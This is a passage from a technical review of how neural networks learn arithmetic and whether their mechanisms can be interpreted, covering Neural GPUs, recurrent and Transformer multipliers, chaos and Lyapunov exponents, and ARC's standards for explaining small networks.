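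Averaging did not help with long carries, on which all the models failed. The study tested these with numbers whose product is a power of the base or one less. For example, in 8 × 125 = 1000 the column totals, including carries, are 40, 20 and 10, and in 27 × 37 = 999 they are 49, 39 and 9. Each column's digit is the last digit of its total, so a zero comes from a total that is a multiple of ten, and a nine from a total one below. An error of 1 in such a total can also make the next carry wrong, so these products are a severe test of whether a network computes its carries exactly.

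More training on long carries may not fix the problem. In the same study's addition experiments, models trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carry chains of length 20 but not 30. The random seed also mattered a great deal. The best of 1121 decimal adders worked up to 112 columns, but most failed on much shorter chains.

Writing the numbers one above the other helped small Neural GPUs learn binary addition but made multiplication harder to learn. Addition pairs only the digits that this layout aligns, whereas multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. This explains why the layout would help multiplication less, but not why it makes learning harder.

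Neither study worked out how the Neural GPU multiplies. Kaiser and Sutskever made a video of its states and described what it shows for a simpler task, copying a sequence twice. In that task, the network visibly moves part of its contents along the grid.

### Recurrent networks that write down their working

An ordinary recurrent network can multiply long numbers if it has somewhere to write. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) tested an Elman network and a GRU as controllers for the grid agents described earlier, which learn from the recorded moves of a correct program.

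Each record lists the symbol in every cell the program visited, the symbol it wrote there and the direction it moved, but not the program's internal state. The network therefore has to learn what to remember between steps.

The binary program first copies the problem into the row below, one cell further left and without the last digit of the second number, and repeats this until only one digit of the second number is left. It then replaces each row with a partial product, which is the first number if the last digit in that row is 1 and zeros if it is 0. Finally, it adds the rows from the top down. For 101 × 11 (5 × 3), the partial products are two copies of 101, the lower one shifted one place to the left, and their sum is 1111, or 15.

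The program adds only two numbers at a time, so its carry is always 0 or 1. The grid holds the operands and partial products, and the controller's state holds the carry and the current stage of the multiplication. Thirty-two states are therefore enough for binary numbers of any length.

The Elman network and the GRU each had 64 units and learned binary multiplication from 100 records, with numbers of at most five bits. Both then passed tests on thousand-bit numbers, which included ten random pairs and all four pairings of all-0 and all-1 numbers. Multiplying two numbers with a thousand 1s takes 15,012,991 actions, and the networks had to get every one right. They received the program's record as input during the tests, but this didn't help them pass, because a network that gets every action right would have produced the same record by itself. The results come from one selected run per architecture,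 so they don't show how often training succeeds.

Papazov and colleagues analysed a third kind of controller in more detail, the differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). It has a separate matrix for each symbol and no activation function:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

The method for extracting an automaton links all hidden states closer together than a chosen distance and treats each linked group as one state. If the same group and input symbol lead to several groups, it merges those groups. If the groups to be merged require different actions, it halves the distance and starts again. The extracted automata had 61 states for binary multiplication and 182 for decimal, compared with 32 and 108 in the original programs. Some of the extra states distinguish situations the program treats alike, such as copying the first digit of a row and copying a later one.

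They then proved that both automata choose the same actions as the original programs on numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. The proofs apply to the trained networks only if no further input would change the extracted automaton. The evidence for this is stronger in binary, where the automaton stopped changing at the 42nd of 100 inputs, than in decimal, where it was still changing shortly before the 1870th of 2000.

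Papazov and colleagues also constructed a 38-state controller that matches the binary program on all numbers of up to five bits but stops too early on longer ones, so tests alone cannot show that a controller works on numbers of every length. Training on short examples cannot rule out such a controller either, so the networks' success on long numbers must depend partly on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

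All of the proofs concern DFSTs, not the Elman network or the GRU. None of these studies analyzes the internal workings of an ordinary recurrent network that has learned to multiply without external memory, so it remains unknown how such a network would store its operands.

### A Transformer that stores pairs of digits

The closest detailed accounts of learned multiplication are about Transformers. Bai and colleagues compared ways of training a small Transformer, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers written with the lowest digit first.

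| Training | Correct products |
|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | Less than 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 100% |
| Problems and answers, with an added target for the column total | 99% |

In implicit chain of thought, the training examples at first contain the intermediate steps of the calculation. Training then removes these steps a few symbols at a time, until only the problem and the answer are left. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better than the small one when trained only on problems and answers.

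The successful model works in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head combines mainly two digits, one from each number, and the model stores the result at some position in the text. When the model later writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer collect the stored results for that digit. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The model stores $a_2b_0$ at the position of $b_0$ and the other two at the position of $b_2$. It stores $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, which are needed for the carry, at the position of the answer's first digit.

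Bai and colleagues describe what a head stores as a partial product, but it is really a weighted average of two vectors:

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

$A_i$ and $B_j$ depend on the two digits, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. The possible averages form a large pattern of ten clusters, one for each value of one digit, and each cluster repeats the pattern on a smaller scale for the other digit (a Minkowski sum). The average can identify the pair of digits but cannot multiply them. For example, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 have the same product but generally lie at different points. A later, nonlinear part of the model has to turn the pairs into numbers that it can add.

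The evidence that the model uses column totals comes from the probes for running sums described earlier, since each running sum is a column total plus the incoming carry. Bai and colleagues also changed single digits of the problem and measured the effect on the output. In the unsuccessful model, some digits had too little influence on the middle of the answer. The successful model showed the expected influences, but any model that multiplies correctly must show them, whatever method it uses.

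Bai and colleagues found further support by adding a training target. They trained two heads in the second layer to make the column total linearly readable, and accuracy rose from less than 1% to 99%. This shows that learning the column total is useful, but confirming that the other successful model uses it would require changing the total inside that model and observing the answer. The model with the added target also developed a head that attends to all the required digits at once, so the two successful models may work somewhat differently.

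Just before the output, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form the other, with digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, at matching corners. This is a rotation code that combines parity with the remainder after division by 5. Six periodic functions of the digit fit the model's final states with a median $R^2$ of 0.99, and its digit vectors with 0.84. Each fit has six coefficients for only ten values, so even unrelated numbers would give an $R^2$ of about 0.56 on average. Bai and colleagues also report perfect fits using all frequencies, but these aren't evidence for a rotation code because those functions can fit any ten values.

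Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails because it does not lead the model to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure to writing the problem in a single line. It argues that multiplication needs only local steps if one arranges the digits as a two-dimensional outer product, with a cell for each pair, and that 321 parameters are then enough. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the outer product already brings together every pair of digits, which the Transformer has to do through attention.

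### How a multiplying Transformer represents its carry

Putting spaces between digits can help even when the problem stays on a single line. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* trained six-layer Transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with the most significant digit first and no intermediate steps. Three models trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% of products right. A model trained without spaces got 1%, but the study trained only one such model.

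A Transformer predicts each symbol from the position before it. Without spaces, the position that holds one digit also has to predict the next, whereas with spaces the model predicts each answer digit from the space before it. The study suggests that this explains the improvement, but the spaces also give the model more positions for calculation, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

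The models learned the outer digits of the product first and the middle ones last. The middle columns contain the most partial products and can receive large carries, up to 30 in the study's data. The failed models of Bai and colleagues similarly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit, but never learned the four in between.

After the fourth of the model's six layers, the activations at the position that predicts the thousands digit form a ring when projected onto a few dimensions. The carry into the thousands column increases around the ring, which the study interprets as the model representing the carry as an angle. This is plausible, but such projections can bend an ordered line into an arch, so the evidence is stronger for the ordering by carry than for the circular code.

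Patching shows that the model uses the activations at this position. For each problem with a carry of 10 into the thousands column, the experimenters chose another with a carry of 5 and a column sum as close as possible to the first. If the column sum is 63, for example, the digit should change from 3 (63 + 10 = 73) to 8 (63 + 5 = 68). Copying the activations at this position alone produced the expected digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. A wider test with several differences between carries, averaged over two models, gave 95% to 100%.

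These tests do not show whether the position holds the carry or the column total, because copying either one gives the same digit when the source and target column sums are equal. The study notes that unequal sums would distinguish them. Suppose the source problem has a column sum of 61 and a carry of 5, and the target again has a column sum of 63. Copying only the carry would give 63 + 5 = 68 and the digit 8, while copying the total would give 61 + 5 = 66 and the digit 6.

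The model handles the next higher column differently. Up to the fourth layer, patching the position that predicts its digit had no effect, but patching the position for the digit to its left had an effect in 36% to 39% of cases. The model apparently computes this carry at the neighbouring position, which also needs it, and then passes it on. The study did not identify the attention heads responsible.

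Most of the remaining errors are off by one and occur in the two middle digits. A carry that is one too high or too low would cause such errors, but so would a small error in a rotation code for the digit itself. Products that end in a row of nines could help distinguish these causes, because an error in the carry into one column would often spread to the next.

### What could carry over to a recurrent network

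The findings about numbers and their codes are the most likely to apply to recurrent networks, because they don't depend on having a separate vector for each position.

| Finding in a Transformer | Counterpart in an ordinary recurrent network |
|---|---|
| Column total as an intermediate quantity | Likely if the network multiplies by columns |
| Rotation code for the written digit | Possible, since a recurrent network used one for addition modulo 113 |
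| Carry values in order along a curve | Possible |
| Pairs of digits stored at positions in the text and collected by attention | None, because there is only one hidden state |
| Carry passed on from a neighbouring position | None |
| Benefit from separators | Possible, because each separator allows another update |

A recurrent network that encodes carries in numerical order could tolerate small errors in them. The next carry is the column total divided by 10 and rounded down, so an error of 0.3 in the incoming carry usually disappears. The error matters only when the total is close to a multiple of ten, as in the products that the Neural GPU got wrong.

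A recurrent network could also form the averages that appear in the Transformer's first layer, because its input weights add the codes of the two digits that arrive together, but this only covers the pairs $a_kb_k$. For all other pairs, at least one digit has to come from the hidden state, and the required pairs change at every step.

A network without attention can line up the digits by moving those of one number along a row of storage places while those of the other stay where they are. In 47 × 86, the fixed places hold 6 and 8. When the network reaches the tens column, the moving places hold 4 and 7, and multiplying the facing digits gives the correct column sum, 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80. At the next step, the moving row shifts by one place to 0, 4 and 7, facing 6, 8 and 0, which gives the next correct sum, 4 × 8 = 32. The movement is easy to learn, as shown by Michaud and colleagues' network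 that adds the last five numbers. Writing each digit of the other number into a new fixed place would be harder, because the network also has to keep track of which place comes next.

Probes could test whether a network uses this design. A probe trained to read the tens digit of the fixed number should keep working at later steps. If the network moves the other number, a probe trained on that number's tens digit should instead read its hundreds digit one step later, because the hundreds digit has moved into the same place.

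## Whether chaotic dynamics prevent interpretation

Following a stored digit from one place to the next, as such a probe would do, is possible only if the hidden state changes in an orderly way. There is a general argument that one can't count on this in a recurrent network. It has four steps:

1. A recurrent network is a nonlinear dynamical system: it computes each state from the previous one by a rule that isn't linear.
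2. Nonlinear dynamical systems can be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two states grow exponentially.
3. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead without running it.
4. Therefore nobody can understand the algorithm that such a network carries out.

Few people defend all four steps. Munigety (2026) comes closest, writing in *Between Amnesia and Chaos* that the path from input to output in a trained network of oscillators is "no more legible than for any chaotic system". In *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) describe the dynamics of Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs as irregular and unpredictable, and propose a non-chaotic network that they consider interpretable.

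A stronger version of the argument replaces chaos with computational irreducibility. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) calls a process irreducible if computing its $n$th state requires following the same path as a simulation of all the earlier steps, and proves that no calculation of that state can then be faster than the simulation. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2025) argues that training picks out irreducible computations that happen to give the right results, so we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does. Some writers on AI safety conclude that we will learn more from running a system in its intended environment than from studying its internals.

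*How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (Vakilipourtakalou and Mou, 2020) denies that networks in real use are chaotic. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (Hess, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to be chaotic on purpose and calls the results highly interpretable. Nobody disputes that recurrent networks are nonlinear, and an adder must be nonlinear to compute carries.

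### Measuring chaos in a network that receives inputs

To look for chaos, one runs a network twice on the same inputs, starting from two slightly different hidden states, and follows the difference between them. The Jacobian $J_t$ is a matrix that turns a tiny difference at one step into the difference at the next. For the Elman network it is

$$J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_t^2)\, U$$

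which is the recurrent matrix $U$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at that unit. The product of the Jacobians gives the effect of many steps, and the largest Lyapunov exponent is its average growth rate per step:

$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \lVert J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 \rVert$$

On average, a tiny difference between two states grows or shrinks by a factor of $e^\lambda$ at each step. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) uses this definition with or without external input. It calls a trajectory chaotic if $\lambda$ is positive, the states stay within bounds, and the trajectory doesn't settle into a repeating cycle. The bounds are needed because otherwise the states could move apart forever.

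The base 4 carry unit from earlier, $h_t = \tanh\big(10\,(a_t + b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} - 3)\big)$, makes a simple example because its Jacobian is a single number:

$$J_t = 5\,(1 - h_t^2)$$

Suppose the unit holds a carry and the next two digits sum to 3. The input to tanh is then 5, so $h_t = 0.99991$ and $J_t = 0.00091$, whose natural logarithm is −7.0. If every column sums to 3, $J_t$ has this value at each step, so $\lambda = -7.0$. With random digits, the input to tanh is usually further from 0, and $\lambda$ falls to about −24.5.

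An RNN's Lyapunov exponent depends on its inputs as well as its weights. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) explains that a network has the same stability properties for all input sequences drawn from one stationary distribution, but can have different ones for another distribution.

A network with a strongly negative exponent can still have a long memory. As long as the columns sum to 3, states near 1 stay near 1 and states near −1 stay near −1, so the carry lasts indefinitely. The exponent describes only how tiny differences between states grow or shrink, but the states for the two carries are about 2 apart.

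The same unit stretches differences near its threshold, where $h_t = 0$ and $J_t = 5$. If it held 0.01 and the following columns all summed to 3, its next values would be 0.05, 0.24, 0.84 and almost 1. Starting from −0.01, it would approach −1 instead. Two nearly equal states would become opposite carries within four steps, and then the difference would stop growing. Any smooth unit that makes a sharp yes-or-no decision stretches differences somewhere, so expansion over a few steps isn't a sign of chaos.

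A network with 16 ReLU units finds the second-largest of ten numbers. In an online discussion, a commenter combined several of its updates into one linear operator and reported the operator's spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. It was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest came first. A value above 1 means the operator stretches some direction over those steps. But the network stops after ten inputs, and ReLU units have no upper limit, so some of the stretching may only rescale the stored values. The figures show local expansion, but nobody has shown that it leads to chaos.

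In a network with many units, the product of Jacobians soon becomes too large or too small to compute directly, so Vogt and colleagues follow a set of perpendicular directions instead. At each step they apply the Jacobian, record how far each direction has stretched, and make the directions perpendicular again (a QR decomposition). For LSTMs that predicted text or human movement, they used 100 steps on each of ten input sequences, and the calculation took about 4% of the training time.

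### Evidence from random and trained networks

The strongest results in favour of chaos concern random weights. In *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks*, Chatziafratis, Sanford and colleagues (2022) study a network with no external input whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. A layer of $k$ ReLU units computes the next number, which the network clips to the same range. He initialisation, a common way of choosing random starting weights, gives the weights variance $2/k$. With these weights, the network is chaotic with at least some fixed probability, which they describe as small, however many units it has. The probability of chaos is at most $1/k$ for much smaller weights and approaches 1 as the weights grow.

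They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points. Any two trajectories from this set come arbitrarily close again and again, but never stay close. A cycle of length three is enough to prove that such a set exists. For example, the rule that doubles numbers up to 1/2 and sends a larger $x$ to $2(1-x)$ takes 2/9 to 4/9, then 8/9, then back to 2/9.

Such a set can still have zero probability of containing a randomly chosen starting point. Chatziafratis and colleagues write that their theorem rules this out, but as stated it guarantees only that the set is uncountable. When the condition they use in the proof holds, the network also sends a whole interval of starting points to exactly 0, where its state then stays.

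*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) calculates all the Lyapunov exponents of very large random networks and finds that their chaos is extensive, meaning that the number of unstable directions grows in proportion to the number of units. These results don't cover trained networks. According to *KPFlow* (2025), recurrent networks trained on a single task tend to settle into simple attractors, which are sets of states that nearby trajectories approach. On one task, the attractor consists of fixed points at the corners of a cube.

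Vakilipourtakalou and Mou looked for chaos throughout training. They trained an Elman network and an LSTM on *Anna Karenina*, let them generate text by feeding each predicted word back as the next input, and checked whether the words began to repeat. In about 15,000 runs per setting, from different starting points, every run ended in a repeating sequence. These are the average lengths of the sequences:

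| Passes through the training text | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 4 | 39 | 234 | 182 | 101 |
| LSTM | 3 | 27 | 2,408 | 3,713 | 4,018 |

When Vakilipourtakalou and Mou set the input to zero, every run settled at a single fixed point. They computed no Lyapunov exponents, and repeating words don't prove that the hidden states repeat. Still, a chaotic hidden state would be unlikely to produce the same sequence of words several times in a row. They also suggest that chaos might improve generated text by preventing repetition.

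Laurent and von Brecht did find chaos in a 228-unit LSTM trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With all inputs set to zero, two states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each entry eventually moved far apart. When the LSTM read real words instead, even two very different starting states came together after about 70 steps. The two studies disagree about networks without input, perhaps because they used different texts and network sizes, but neither found chaos in a network working on real text.

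A digit-serial adder receives new digits at every step, so it resembles the LSTM reading real words. A network that reads the whole problem before writing the answer receives no new digits while it writes, so it is closer to the case without input. Results for one format may therefore not apply to the other.

The chaos-free network that Laurent and von Brecht propose predicted words almost as well as an LSTM of the same size. On the Penn Treebank, its perplexity (roughly, the number of words it was choosing between) was 106.3, compared with 105.1 for the LSTM. Chaos is therefore not necessary for good word prediction. Without input, the network's activations all fade to zero, so every activation can be traced to the data. This makes the network easier to follow, but one would still have to work out which algorithm it applies.

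Some other ways of preventing chaos would also prevent addition. Mikhaeil and colleagues point out that forcing a network to converge to a single fixed point rules out multistability, the ability to remain in any of several stable states. An adder needs this ability to hold a carry of either 0 or 1.

Munigety reports positive exponents in networks of 20 oscillators, which are masses connected by springs. Munigety manually set the damping, which determines how quickly their motion dies away. As the damping increased from 0.005 to 0.6, the exponent fell from +0.23 to −0.028, crossing zero at 0.121. When discussing interpretability, Munigety presents the positive exponents as a property of trained networks, but the description of the experiment mentions no training. In a separate experiment, networks learned to recall a bit after a delay, and their damping settled between 0.07 and 0.23. Munigety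 interprets this as training that leads to the edge of chaos, where small differences neither grow nor shrink rapidly (*Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025).

The average damping was below 0.121 for six of the nine delays, which suggests a slightly positive exponent. But training also changed the masses and springs, so damping alone doesn't determine the exponent of a trained network. The networks with the lowest damping, 0.069, had to recall a bit after one step and did so perfectly. If they were chaotic, the chaos didn't stop them from working reliably over that delay.

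Chaos also makes a network harder to train, because backpropagation multiplies the same Jacobians that appear in the Lyapunov exponent. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that gradients stay bounded when a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, and diverge when it is chaotic. Gradient descent should therefore have difficulty producing a chaotic adder if the training sums are long. This difficulty is smaller for short sums, because with an exponent of 0.1, a small difference between hidden states grows only 2.7-fold over ten columns.

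On longer sums, such a network would probably fail. A 32-bit rounding error of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ would grow to 0.1 in about 143 columns, and if it affected the carry, the network would begin to output wrong digits. A network that adds much longer numbers correctly is therefore unlikely to be chaotic in the part of its state that holds the carry.

Training can also be chaotic, which is a separate matter. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a feed-forward network trained to recognise handwritten digits. At some learning rates, the weights of two copies that started out almost identical moved apart exponentially during training. This makes it hard to predict which weights training will produce, but the weights are fixed once training stops, and researchers can study them as usual.

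None of these studies measured the exponent of a network trained on arithmetic. The closest evidence is that the noise-trained base 4 adder returned to its clusters after small pushes, which points to a negative exponent. Measuring it in other adders would take little computation. The test sums should include long carry chains, since an instability could go unnoticed with random sums.

### A changed digit and a disturbed state

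Addition is very sensitive to its inputs, and this is easy to confuse with chaos. For example, 999 + 0 is 0999 and 999 + 1 is 1000, so changing one input digit by 1 correctly changes all four output digits.

In the ones column, the new digit changes the carry from 0 to 1. This difference passes unchanged through the next two columns, and the fourth column, 0 + 0, writes the carry and clears it. In a chaotic network, a tiny difference between two states would grow even if both runs received the same digits. Here the difference comes from the changed digit and is full-sized from the start. To test an adder for chaos, one has to keep the digits fixed and disturb only the hidden state.

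### Digits packed into one number

A network could also use a chaotic rule as part of an algorithm that is easy to understand. Suppose that it stores a whole operand as one fraction $x$. To write a digit $d$, it computes

$$x \to \frac{x + d}{10}$$

Reading 478 from left to right takes $x$ from 0 to 0.4, then 0.74, then 0.874. To read a digit back, the network multiplies by 10, takes the whole part as the digit and keeps the rest:

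$$x \to 10x \bmod 1$$

From 0.874 it gets 8 and keeps 0.74, then gets 7 and keeps 0.4, then gets 4 and keeps 0. This gives the digits lowest first, the order needed for column addition.

The reading rule is a standard example of a chaotic map. Except where the value wraps around, it multiplies every small difference by 10, so its Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Writing a digit divides every difference by 10, which gives an exponent of −2.30. If a network reads and writes the same number of digits in each problem, the two effects cancel and the exponent averages to zero over many problems. Measuring the exponent only while the network writes its answers would be misleading.

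Precision limits how many digits one number can hold. The earlier limit of about seven digits for a 32-bit number comes from its 24 significant bits. A 64-bit number has 53, enough for about fifteen digits, while a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits holds only three. Reading further gives rounding errors instead of stored digits. Each reading step also removes at least one binary place, so a 32-bit fraction of at least 0.1 reaches exactly 0 within 27 steps. A network with finitely many possible states and a constant input must eventually repeat itself, so chaos in the strict sense can't continue forever on a computer, although the network can be very sensitive to small changes for a long time before it repeats.

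Packed digits would be harder to find than separate carry states. A linear probe could recover the most recent digit fairly well, because $x$ increases steadily with it. The earliest digit of 478 affects only the third decimal place of 0.874. That digit cycles from 0 to 9 a hundred times as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so a linear probe would miss it. This difficulty comes from the encoding and would be the same even if the network never read the digits back. None of the trained adders described so far is known to store its operands this way.

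### Predicting a network and understanding it

Chaos limits prediction when one doesn't know the exact starting state. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, give the number of steps before an initial error $\delta$ grows to an unacceptable error $\Delta$ as roughly

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

For packed digits, $\lambda = \ln 10$, so measuring the starting state ten times more precisely gives only one more correct step. Weather forecasters can't avoid this problem because they never know the exact state of the atmosphere, but a researcher can copy a network's weights and activations exactly and run it again. Different hardware may round differently, which would eventually change the results if the network were chaotic.

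Knowing the exact state doesn't provide a shortcut to later states, but some chaotic systems have one. The digit that the reading rule produces at step $n$ is the whole part of $10^n x$, modulo 10, so one can calculate it without the steps in between. Some systems that aren't chaotic have no known shortcut. A digital computer corrects small voltage errors at every step, yet it can run programs whose results nobody knows how to find faster than by running them. So evidence of chaos isn't evidence of irreducibility, or vice versa.

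Gonzalez and colleagues connect chaos to how quickly a network can run on parallel hardware. Their method guesses the states at all $T$ steps, checks how well each state follows from the previous one, and corrects them all at once. If the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, errors in the guess fade along the sequence, and the method needs time proportional to at most $(\log T)^2$ instead of $T$. If the exponent is positive, a sequence can satisfy the update rule almost perfectly at every step and still be far from the true one, so the method converges too slowly to be useful. Even when the method is faster, it still evaluates the network at every step and saves time only by using many processors.

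Column addition has a much simpler shortcut. To find the carry into the millionth column, we check the column before it, and if its digits sum to 9, we keep moving back until we reach a column whose digits don't. For random decimal digits, this takes 1.1 columns on average. The carry is therefore not irreducible, although a person who adds from the right computes it column by column. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work in which irreducibility seemed to depend on how the problem is represented.

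One can understand a procedure even when there is no shortcut to its result. Anyone who has learned long multiplication knows what each step does and why, but must still work through the columns to find the product of two fifty-digit numbers. Hess and colleagues make a similar distinction for networks that imitate chaotic systems. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) explains how to analyse a related type of network. If only $P$ of its units use ReLU and the others are linear, the hidden states fall into $2^P$ regions, and the update is linear within each region. One can then solve for the fixed points and cycles and describe a trajectory by the regions it visits. This analysis doesn't make distant states easier to forecast. It also describes the geometry of the motion more than an algorithm, so it doesn't prove that a chaotic network doing arithmetic would be easy to decode.

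The largest exponent also doesn't indicate whether chaos affects the calculation. Suppose we add a chaotic fourth unit to the proven three-unit adder, with no connection to the other units. The largest exponent is now positive, but the network still adds correctly, and the formulas for the first three units still explain every digit. In a trained network, one would have to check whether the unstable directions affect the carry or the output, for example by disturbing the state along them.

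One of Wolfram's models is a grid of cells, each following one of two rules. A search changes one cell's rule at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats until the pattern survives for exactly 50 steps. It usually finds complicated solutions with no recognisable mechanism, even though placing the second rule at a single well-chosen cell would be enough. Wolfram infers that neural networks also succeed by such computations. His argument doesn't depend on chaos, so a negative Lyapunov exponent wouldn't refute it.

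But that goal involves only one starting pattern, so many accidental solutions can satisfy it. An adder has to handle every possible carry chain, so far fewer accidental solutions would work. The binary adder that Michaud and colleagues converted into a short program had a recognisable mechanism, even though gradient descent started from random weights. Other arithmetic networks fit Wolfram's description better. For example, the Neural GPUs that failed to multiply 2 by 2 after 99 zeros probably didn't use a clean column method. Wolfram also expects "limited pockets of computational reducibility", and small adders could be among them. The evidence from arithmetic therefore shows that some trained networks have a describable mechanism, but not how common such mechanisms are in larger networks.

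*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. This can't be true if the model's complexity is its number of units or weights. We could add a thousand idle units to the three-unit adder, and the same three formulas would still describe it exactly on every input. The theorem can hold only if complexity means something like the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. For addition, that program is very short, however large or unstable the network is.

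## How network size and task complexity limit interpretation

Even when a very short program can do a task, a network trained on that task may be one that nobody can fully explain. To find the second-largest of ten numbers, a program only has to remember the two largest numbers so far, with their positions, and compare each new number with them. Several people have studied a recurrent network with 16 units and 432 weights that learned this task, but it is still mostly unexplained. The network is part of *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of recurrent networks and Transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released the collection as test cases for attempts to understand a network completely.

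The inputs are real numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution rather than digits, so the task has no columns or carries. But like an adder, the network has to keep partial results in its hidden state, and it is small enough to print on one page.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than inferred from test runs. Someone who knows only that the network chooses among ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%. That estimate is mechanistic but very crude, so ARC grades estimates in two ways.

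One is to compare the estimate with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, running it on $n$ random inputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. For an accuracy of 95.3%, a thousand runs typically miss by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate is competitive if it has no larger an error for the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a formal version. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, an estimator $G$ may take as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M$, and must satisfy

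$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M]$$

The estimator also receives an explanation of the network, and the explanation's length can grow only in proportion to the number of weights. If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer, so ARC asks many questions about the same network. For an adder, one could fix the first number at random and ask for the accuracy over all second numbers. A short explanation is too short to list an answer for every first number.

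ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as $100/2^n$, because there is no known reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

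Rare failures justify this caution. Suppose an adder fails only when a carry chain is ten columns long. Measuring its failure rate by sampling would take billions of random ten-digit sums, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate the rate directly.

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a correct choice between two positions carries one bit of surprise for someone who expects the network to guess. The total is the surprise of whatever one had to check in the weights while building the explanation, plus the surprise that the network's accuracy still causes afterwards. This resembles the description length that Lan and colleagues minimised to find their adder. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which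 is at most the storage size of the weights.

### Ten parameters

The networks for this task have ReLU units and no constants:

$$h_{t+1} = \max(0,\ W h_t + w x_t)$$

After the network processes the last number, an output layer scores each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with $d$ units and $n$ numbers has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters.

The smallest network that ARC describes has two units and reads two numbers, and its task is to identify the smaller one. In a version with weights set by hand, the units hold $\max(0, x_0)$ and $\max(0, -x_0)$ after reading $x_0$, then $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$ after reading $x_1$. The output layer subtracts one from the other to give the first position a score of $x_1 - x_0$ and the second a score of $x_0 - x_1$. For 3 followed by 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first number.

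The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't match exactly. The difference between its scores always has the form

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on which units are active. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the correct answer changes, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. They agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The small mismatch tilts the network's dividing line away from the correct one and leaves two thin slivers of wrong answers, which cover $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of the directions in the plane. That predicts one error in about 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to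 do as well.

The explanation requires about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges takes 4 bits, and checking that they are nearly equal in the other two takes 22. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection that training performed, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. Nobody measured that selection directly, so even here the claim of full understanding involves some judgement.

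### Why checking every case stops working

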